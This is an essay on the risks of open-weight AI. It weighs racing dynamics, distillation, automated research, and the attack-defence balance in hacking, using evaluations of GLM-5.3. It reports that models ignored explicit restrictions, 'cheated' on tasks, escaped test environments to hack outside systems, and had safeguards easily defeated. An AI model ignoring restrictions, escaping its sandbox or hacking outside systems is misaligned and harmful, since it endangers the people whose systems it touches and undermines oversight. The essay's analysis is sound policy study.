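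Developers of closed models also have an interest in the outcome, since they would benefit if governments restricted downloadable competitors. OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned in August of a major cyberattack risk from GLM-5.3, and Anthropic published a report in October making a similar argument. Their interest is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but not to dismiss it, and the same applies to Huang's support for open models.

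Giving the test to governments removes the commercial motive but may introduce a national one. Özcan and colleagues foresaw that the United States might encourage open weights up to some level of capability and protect anything more capable as a national security asset. This would look much like their own scheme, but its thresholds would depend on America's lead over other countries. The United States might then keep a harmless model secret because it was strategically valuable, and release a dangerous one because foreigners already had it.

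A fairer test would have criteria that developers knew before they trained a model, examiners with no product to sell, and a way to appeal. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 sell no models, but both belong to governments that compete with China. Özcan and colleagues hope that an international network of safety institutes can agree on common tests, although they note that its members have different priorities. Britain's institute concentrates on frontier risks, while Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications. Z.ai and Moonshot would have little reason to accept the network's verdict unless Chinese experts had helped write the test, and American companies could likewise demand that American experts help write any test developed in Beijing.

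## Whether shared code makes developers take more risks

A developer that is far ahead can stop to fix a dangerous system, but one that is barely ahead may be overtaken if it does. Bostrom thinks that sharing source code and scientific results would leave the leader with more rivals close behind, and that this could make AGI more dangerous even if nobody misused the shared code. His argument assumes that a leader would use its lead to work on safety. It also assumes that keeping code private preserves a lead, which is not obvious.

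### What a leader can do with a lead

Developers may be unable to do some safety work in advance. Bostrom imagines a control method that depends on the details of the finished system, so developers can complete it only after everything else works. If this takes six months, a developer with a one-year lead can stop to do it and still finish first, but a developer with a three-month lead would lose that lead, perhaps to a rival who will launch without the safeguard. If enough developers are near the frontier, Bostrom expects at least one to be willing to launch without it.

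A safeguard may also make a system worse at its job. In one of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer that used the safe AI would soon be overtaken if its lead was small. With a large lead, it could accept the slower speed until it found a safeguard that slowed the AI less, or use the time to persuade others not to launch the faster version.

Bostrom also suspects that openness would leave less time for safety research. Safety researchers already share much of their work, so a general move to openness would speed them up less than other AI researchers. He gives this little weight because he doubts that openness would change the pace of AI much.

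Competition pushes developers to drop only the safety measures that take time or reduce performance. Z.ai's checks on its automatic graders made GLM-5.3 better at programming, so a developer in a hurry would have good reason to keep them. It would be more tempted to skip another month of testing, because its customers might never notice the difference.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument as a game in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

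| Outcome | Payoff to the winner | Payoff to each other team |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's AI works | 1 | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 | 0 |

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins as long as the AI works, to 1, where it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choices.

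Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake if

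*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's expected payoff from winning is *s*, so it wants as much safety as possible without tempting the laggard to overtake. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table shows the result when enmity is 0.5.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
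|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

With an advantage of 0.4 and safety of 0.8, the leader is just secure. The laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.4 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.4, the same as it gets by staying behind. Suppose the advantage shrinks to 0.1 and the leader keeps its safety at 0.8. The laggard can now win with safety of almost 0.7, for a payoff well above the 0.4 it gets by staying behind, so it overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2. If the leader caused this change by publishing its code, it has raised the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%, although neither team has become less skilled or less concerned about disaster.

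The effect of publishing depends on who does it. A laggard that publishes its code does not help itself catch up, and the leader may learn something from the code and pull further ahead. Teams further back are likely to benefit and may catch up with the laggard. Most of today's prominent releases come from developers behind the frontier and usually consist of weights without the training code, so they are poor evidence of what would happen if a leader published the code for an AGI.

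These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure safety or enmity on such scales. The model also assumes one race with one prize, whereas companies now sell a succession of AI systems, and a company that finishes a month late still has customers. That should make companies less willing to take risks with any single release. But the teams in the model know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Real developers may underestimate the danger, which would lead them to take more risks than the model predicts.

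### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. They draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to *µ* equally likely. A large *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners. In every version of the model, a smaller *µ* makes disaster more likely. Shared code would probably reduce *µ*, because it removes one difference between teams.

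With known capabilities, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), or *µ*/3 for two teams. Substituting this average into the formula above gives a total risk of 1 − *µ*/(3*e*) when *µ* is smaller than *e*, which agrees with the paper's general result. The next table applies the paper's formulas with *µ* = 1, which makes the full range of skill count as much in the race as the full range of precautions.

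| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely in all of these cases. With five teams instead of two, the average gap between the top two is half as large, so the leader can take fewer safety precautions without falling behind. The effect reverses when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

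Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry. This is a problem for people who want developers to publish their test results even if they keep their code private. Bostrom accepts that openness about capabilities could worsen a race, but also says it would help society supervise AI and prepare for it.

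In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that researchers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now see from public rankings roughly where everyone's released models stand, and each also knows what it has not yet released. Because they can hardly forget this, the useful comparison is between the last two columns. When enmity is 0.5, the risk is lower if every team knows where the others stand than if each knows only its own position. Publishing test results could therefore make a race between moderately friendly developers safer. At higher enmity, and with a larger *µ*, the risk in the model is lower if the results stay private.

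### When sharing makes a race safer

Openness could also improve safety under the formula *s* = Δ/*e*. Publication shrinks the leader's advantage (Δ), but it may reduce enmity (*e*) between rivals. Safety (*s*) improves if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the advantage does.

Suppose a leader has an advantage of 0.4, enmity is 0.5, and publishing the leader's code would halve the advantage to 0.2.

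| Enmity after publication | Safety the leader can afford (0.8 before) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 |

A leader may also have a larger advantage than it needs to be totally safe. If its advantage is 0.8 and enmity is 0.5, it could give away 0.3 of the advantage without having to take any more risk.

Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries, joint projects, and agreement on common aims as ways to build trust. Bostrom suggests that developers could own shares in each other, so that each would profit from a rival's success. In the model, cross-ownership works better than publishing code because it reduces enmity without reducing anyone's lead. It may be much harder to arrange between companies whose governments distrust each other.

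Developers can also have ties that nobody designed for this purpose. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many of the AGI projects active in 2020 shared staff or a parent organisation, or worked together. They thought that these links, and the projects' partial agreement on goals, gave the projects much potential to cooperate on safety. That is a reason to think enmity was below its maximum, at least among the mostly small projects in the survey. But people who work for two projects can carry ideas between them, so the same links may make it harder for either project to stay ahead.

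Publication has shown little recent sign of creating goodwill between the United States and China. In July 2026, American officials threatened sanctions within days of Moonshot's promise to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the officials accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and that capable open-weight models undermine the business of America's leading AI companies. A developer that gives away what its rivals sell may make them more hostile, whatever its intentions, and could leave them with less money for research and safety.

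### Whether secrecy keeps a lead

A leading developer loses little by publishing code if its rivals would soon have learned the same things anyway. Bostrom thinks this may be true of work that developers publish long before AGI is possible, since it would probably have spread widely by the final stage of the race. His racing argument applies mainly to what developers publish near the end.

Keeping methods private has evidently not been enough to give closed developers a long lead in released models, although the lead might have been even shorter if they had published. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes a forecast that open models would fall much further behind because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. The essay argues that the gap seemed to be closing, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about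 a year. Epoch AI puts the average gap for 2026 at four months.

One explanation is that other researchers find the same methods, or different ones that work as well. When American officials accused Moonshot of copying, some researchers pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A company cannot prevent such discoveries by guarding its code, so it can only hope to be first. Even published ideas give their inventor a short advantage because, as Bostrom says, copying and implementing them takes time and effort.

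Ideas also spread when staff and interns change jobs, which Bostrom calls an important route. These people may even be more useful to a rival than the code, because they know things nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed.

Theft could end a lead more suddenly. Anthropic accidentally leaked the code for Claude Code, which shows that even a leading developer can fail to keep its code private. If a strong rival obtained stolen training code, the pressure to race might be greater than after an open release, because the theft would shrink the lead and be unlikely to create any goodwill.

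### Distillation

A rival can also learn from a closed model without stealing its source code or weights. In distillation, the rival needs only an account to send the stronger model many requests, then trains its own model on the answers. A developer that sells access can limit distillation by watching for suspicious customers, but keeping the code private does nothing to stop it.

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the agencies said the companies had been doing this since at least late 2024, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The companies allegedly sent requests by several routes to get around restrictions, and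 saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. The advisory named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice.

*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies described distillation as the core of how six companies build their models, rather than a supplement. If that is right, much of the recent progress of open-weight models depends on closed ones. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) points out that open models would then be relying on closed developers' spending.

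China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan notes that the ministry did not dispute any of the specific claims, such as those about shared subscriptions. The commerce ministry instead called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The two replies are compatible, but the commerce ministry's comes closer to defending distillation than to denying it.

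Some Americans also doubt that distillation explains so much. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to distil American models. Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. Ball's opinion carries some weight because his employer sells competing models and would benefit if people thought Kimi K3 was a copy. Nathan Lambert also thought the effect was overstated and expected distillation to matter less as training methods changed. Both men spoke before the more detailed September advisory, but evidence that a company distilled a model does not show how much its own model improved as a result.

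ABC News quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". A company that only copied would tend to stay behind, though it could overtake by adding its own research. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rival can make the leader less careful just by being close enough to make overtaking tempting. So if distillation keeps Chinese companies a few months behind, it may still increase the pressure on American ones.

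### Compute and automated research

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (November 2026), danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that current open models could not begin to improve themselves because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work for long enough. Developers behind the frontier also lack the compute to use these models for such research, and compute is harder to copy than ideas. In danielms's view, the closed laboratories' internal models are far ahead and the gap is probably widening.

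The comparison with internal models matters because the usual measures of the gap cover only released models. A laboratory might privately use a much better model for research while its public products were only a few months ahead. Rivals cannot distil a model they have no access to, so withholding the model itself may protect a lead that withholding only its code would not.

To support the claim that the gap is widening, danielms cites *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current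 acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

These figures are uncertain. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to automate than the rest of research. Anthropic's acceleration widens its lead over open developers only if they have sped up less, which cannot be established by assessing Anthropic alone.

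If the frontier does advance twice as fast, though, the same gap in months means a larger gap in ability. Four months at the new pace would bring roughly as much progress as eight months at the old one. Closed developers could therefore be increasing their lead in ability even if open models stay four months behind.

Automated research could also make a small lead grow. A developer with the best AI system for research can use it to build a better one while its rivals still use older models. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

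In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Such abilities soon become publicly available. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are also improving quickly at work relevant to AI research.

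Anthropic evidently believes that secrecy still offers some protection. METR says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason, that these confidential details might speed up its competitors, is the racing argument in practice. Because of the redactions, outsiders have to take METR's word for conclusions that bear on everyone's safety.

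A longer lead over one rival would let a developer be more cautious, but only if no other rival is close behind. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open model and argues that, if closed AI were safe and open AI dangerous, those months would give people time to prepare. The pause in Bostrom's example is also six months. But if a second closed laboratory were one month behind and refused to wait, the leading laboratory could not use all six months, even if it kept its code from the public.

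danielms does not expect the leading companies to use their advantage for safety, and wants governments to make them stop frontier development without banning open-weight models. That conclusion fits the present situation better than it would fit the release of an AGI. Today's open models may be too weak to automate research, but a leader that published a model capable of it would be giving every rival with enough compute the researcher that had put it ahead.

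## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from public AI

A public model gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. A criminal can use it to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital can use it to look for the weak points first. Which side gains more depends on what each could already do without the model, and on how easily defenders can fix the weaknesses they find. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a general theory of which side gains more. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best-documented case so far, allows a partial test of that theory.

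### Why software security is a poor guide to AI

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same. The team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, published its code partly because they thought defenders needed to study the threat.

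Shevlane and Dafoe reply that disclosure works in computer security because of particular facts about software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers limited protection.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but would hardly have helped them protect their own.

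Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be harder to fix than software flaws because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software update can change. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor private calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

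They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, so publication might still be right in some of those cases.

Hacking is an unusual misuse of AI because the target is mostly software, which defenders can patch, so the case for disclosure should be stronger here than almost anywhere else. If public models favoured attackers even in hacking, advocates of openness would have little reason to expect a better result in other fields. We could infer much less about those fields if the models favoured defenders in hacking.

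### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. Much of this risk depends on whether attackers would have obtained the same knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from other attackers, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. It also depends on whether attackers can use the material. The people who gain most from a release are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use what the developer publishes but not skilled enough to have managed without it.

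The numbers below are invented to show how this works. At each skill level, 100 groups of attackers attempt one attack each.

| Attackers | Successful attacks without the model | Successful attacks with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Competent criminals | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Beginners | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The release raises the number of successful attacks from 100 to 133, so attributing all 133 to the model would overstate its effect fourfold. Looking only at the experts would understate it, because the release made almost no difference to them. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this second mistake in the argument that hostile states could do the research themselves.

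Who benefits depends on what a developer publishes. A new scientific idea mainly helps people who could almost have thought of it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. A model that can plan and carry out a whole attack could help even beginners, because it supplies the skill they lack.

Defenders' gains also depend on what they could already do without the model. A large technology company that could have found the flaws in its own software gains little from a public model, while a volunteer project with no security staff may gain a lot.

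The answer can vary greatly with the choice of baseline. GLM-5.3 adds little compared with the best closed models, but most criminals could not use those freely. A fairer baseline for them is the best model they could already download, plus whatever they could get from a hosted model before its developer noticed.

Developers sometimes add that a rival would soon have published something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision and have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every developer can excuse its own release by saying that another developer would have published anyway.

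### What testers found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the full weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, after a two-week delay for safety checks. Several outside groups have since tested how well it hacks.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. The test was to build exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 of GLM-5.3's 410 attempts succeeded, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be luck. So on this test, GLM-5.3 roughly matched a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The safeguards on GLM-5.3's downloadable weights also proved easy to defeat.

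Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious people can do, but add that defenders can use the same abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, although a company gains no obvious advantage from announcing that a free model nearly equals one of its own. The conclusion about criminals deserves more caution than the test scores, because Anthropic measured what the model can do, not what criminals have done with it.

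A separate assessment published on 17 September by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. This supports Anthropic's view that the release was a real advance for anyone relying on downloadable models, but a ranking among open models does not show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

Japan's AI Safety Institute came closer to measuring what the release added. On 30 October it reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so an attacker who switched to GLM-5.3 gained a much better tool. The evaluation doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed, since writing the exploit is only one part of an attack.

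The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 simulated scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a network, coordinate steps that depended on each other, and recover from failures. It refused none of the tasks and completed three of the scenarios at least once. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model. However, GLM-5.3 failed every attempt at the other ten, and it still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

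Epoch AI's index of hacking ability also suggests a larger gap than Anthropic's test does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing exploits and weaker at other parts of hacking, which would also fit its failures in Irregular's longer scenarios.

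Some scores may also reflect memory more than skill. Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it reconstructed from memory, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only to support a finding it had already made. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted change by comparison, but it couldn't do this with a company's private code. Closed models also rely on memory in this way, so it doesn't explain GLM-5.3's progress relative to them.

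In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after researchers had explicitly told it not to. This should worry defenders more than attackers, because a security team has to give the model access to its own systems and so needs it to follow restrictions. An attacker may not care what else the model damages.

### Whether attacks followed

Some security experts expected trouble before GLM-5.3. In June, after the release of GLM-5.2, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could now run a nearly state-of-the-art hacking agent in private, with no supplier to stop them. Saxe also expected a black market in access to such models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2, but that many of the AI-made exploits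 seen in real use were poor.

In October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release and about four months after GLM-5.2 became available, Nathan Lambert found little public evidence of serious attacks. If these models had made such attacks easy for anyone with a computer, some should have been visible by then, so his finding counts against the most alarming forecasts.

The models' marginal risk may also be smaller than their test scores suggest. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find, without such a model, many of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity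 Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing the British and American test that placed Kimi K3 well below the frontier.

A month without a serious attack can be only weak evidence that a release was safe. Suppose that a dangerous release had a 30% chance of producing a serious and publicly visible attack within a month, and a fairly harmless release a 5% chance. A month without one multiplies the odds that the release was dangerous by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Someone who began at even odds would lower their probability that the release was dangerous from 50% to about 42%. A quiet year would be much stronger evidence, as would a quiet month if experts had been confident of immediate disaster.

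Public evidence of misuse is also harder to get for open models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that developers cannot monitor everyone who uses published weights. A company that hosts a model can find an attack in its own records and report it. Nobody keeps such records for a downloaded copy, and victims may never learn which model the attacker used, if any. The lack of records isn't evidence of secret attacks, but it gives people on both sides of the debate reason to be less confident than they would be about a hosted model.

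Several AI break-ins in the summer of 2026 were accidents. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers revealed cases in which agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases are poor evidence about the effect of publishing weights, since their models were closed.

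### What defenders gained

One of those accidents, the attack on Hugging Face that GLM-5.2 helped contain, became the best-known example of an open model helping a defender. The essay *when guardrails go wrong*, written at the time, calls the incident a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. It argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer", and accuses closed developers of lobbying to hamper their competitors.

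A downloaded model has advantages in an emergency. Defenders often need to analyse attack code, and a hosted model may refuse to help because its filters misclassify this as an attack. Defenders may also be unwilling to send confidential records to another company, especially one whose model is attacking them. But Hugging Face specialises in sharing AI models, so it was far better prepared to run a downloaded model than a hospital or a town council would be. The attacker was also a closed model, so the incident shows that open models can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

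For routine work, the main attraction is price. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* says GLM-5.3 could help companies that want a cheaper way to search for hidden flaws. Z.ai launched the model alongside OpenVuln, a service that scans code for such flaws. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed developers controlling them. A public model helps these open-source developers and small teams most because they have the least expertise of their own. Graphistry, a company that had tested GLM-5.2, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to the frontier.

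Anthropic took the opposite approach with Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that on 7 April Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive use. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The full weights of GLM-5.3 became public 143 days after the launch, so the defenders had nearly five months before anyone could download a model with comparable skill at writing exploits.

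Z.ai's public ledger listed about a quarter as many flaws by August. That doesn't mean restricted access works four times as well, since neither total measures how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. The important difference is timing. Glasswing's members could search for flaws before attackers had a similar model, while a small team that waited for GLM-5.3's weights got them when attackers did.

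Restricted access also disadvantages those left out. Anthropic decided which defenders to trust, and an organisation outside the programme depended on others to find flaws in the software it used. Anthropic also could not control how long the head start would last. It ended when a competitor published a similar model, which could have happened sooner.

Defenders may find most of a program's flaws and still be open to attack. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders have fixed each one with probability *d*, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one. If these chances are all independent, the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5(1 − *d*))^100.

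| Chance that defenders have fixed a given flaw | Usable flaws the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 5 | 99% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

Fixing 90% of a program's flaws gives defenders little protection against an attacker who needs only one, but real attacks often need several flaws in a row, which helps defenders. More importantly, a defender who scans a program with GLM-5.3 sees many of the same flaws that an attacker using GLM-5.3 would see, and fixing those first can leave the attacker with much less to exploit. I think this is the strongest argument for giving defenders the same model that attackers will have, though it works best if defenders get it earlier.

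It also depends on people installing the fixes. Chmura expected Mythos-class models to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and predicted more attacks on known flaws that users had not patched. Successful searches by defenders could add to this problem, because attackers can use a published patch to find where the flaw was. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that old security cameras, door controls and heating systems are especially exposed, since their owners seldom patch them and may not know that they are on the network. These devices are more like the master-key locks in Shevlane and Dafoe's example than like ordinary software.

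Public models probably help well-run organisations defend themselves, but may leave badly maintained systems worse off. The evidence on GLM-5.3 does not yet show which effect is larger. It does support giving defenders a head start when developers can, because defenders can use the time even if the model later becomes public.

### From hacking to biology and AGI

Biology is less favourable to defenders than software is. Vaccines and treatments cannot be sent over the internet like software patches, and for some diseases nobody knows how to make them. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine, and conclude that research on making dangerous viruses has less defensive value when a treatment is unlikely. A five-month head start allowed Glasswing's members to search a great deal of software, but it might not be long enough to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine.

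Attackers face greater obstacles in biology too. A hacking agent can carry out its attack from a computer, but making a virus takes more than instructions such as the smallpox genome. The marginal risk of a public model might therefore stay close to zero until models can replace laboratory skill, and then rise quickly. Several months without an engineered pandemic after a release would be weak evidence of safety, because such pandemics would probably be rarer than that even if the risk were unacceptably high.

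CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. This result shows how often the model refuses, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers would help anyone make a weapon. To estimate how much risk the model adds, testers would have to compare people who use it with similar people who have only textbooks, the internet and older models. The hacking tests of GLM-5.3 cannot replace that comparison.

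People could use an AGI for hacking, biology, fraud and much else, so no single balance between attack and defence would apply to it. It could give its users skills they lack in all these fields, which would bring many more people into the Goldilocks zone. Defenders would have an AGI too and might invent remedies much faster, but they would still need time to manufacture a vaccine or persuade people to change a habit. The experience with hacking is therefore most relevant to an AGI's attacks on software, and least relevant where a remedy requires manufacturing, new laws or changes in people's habits.

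Unintended harm is another difference. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could cover it, with careless users in place of attackers. They give the example of the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released expecting it to be harmless, but that spread far more virulently than he had planned. The main remedy is to fix the technology, which is easiest before publication because later fixes may not reach everyone who has a copy.

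## Whether outsiders can make published AI safer

Supporters of openness expect outsiders to find faults in a public AI and help repair them, as volunteers do with open-source software. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, reports that many researchers, policymakers and companies now see openness as a benefit to safety rather than a risk. Outsiders have done useful safety research on public models. But they learn more by experimenting on a model than by reading it, and their discoveries help the next model much more than the copies people already have.

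### How many eyes help ordinary software

Suppose a program shows private files to anyone who asks, because a programmer forgot to make it check the user's password. The mistake is a missing line in code that people can read. A volunteer notices it, writes the line and sends it to the program's maintainers. They publish a new version, which fixes the flaw on every computer that installs it.

The number of readers matters because each has only a small chance of noticing the mistake. If 300 readers each have an independent 1% chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one will notice. If the code is so obscure that each has only a 0.001% chance, 300 readers have a 0.3% chance between them, and it would take about 300,000 to reach 95%. Having many readers therefore helps only if each has a realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

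*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the argument to models. It predicts that independent researchers, joined by regulators and civil society groups, will find bugs, biases and differences between what a developer claims and what its model does. But each step of the repair is harder for a trained model.

| Step | Ordinary program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Read the code or use the program | Use the model, often with unusual requests |
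| Find the cause | Locate the faulty lines | Study the weights and training data, usually without a complete answer |
| Repair it | Change the lines | Train the model further, then check what else has changed |
| Deliver the repair | Send an update that most users want | Publish new weights that some users will avoid |

A hand-written AGI like OpenCog would be closer to the middle column, at least for faults in its code rather than in what it had learned.

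### What readers can learn from a trained model

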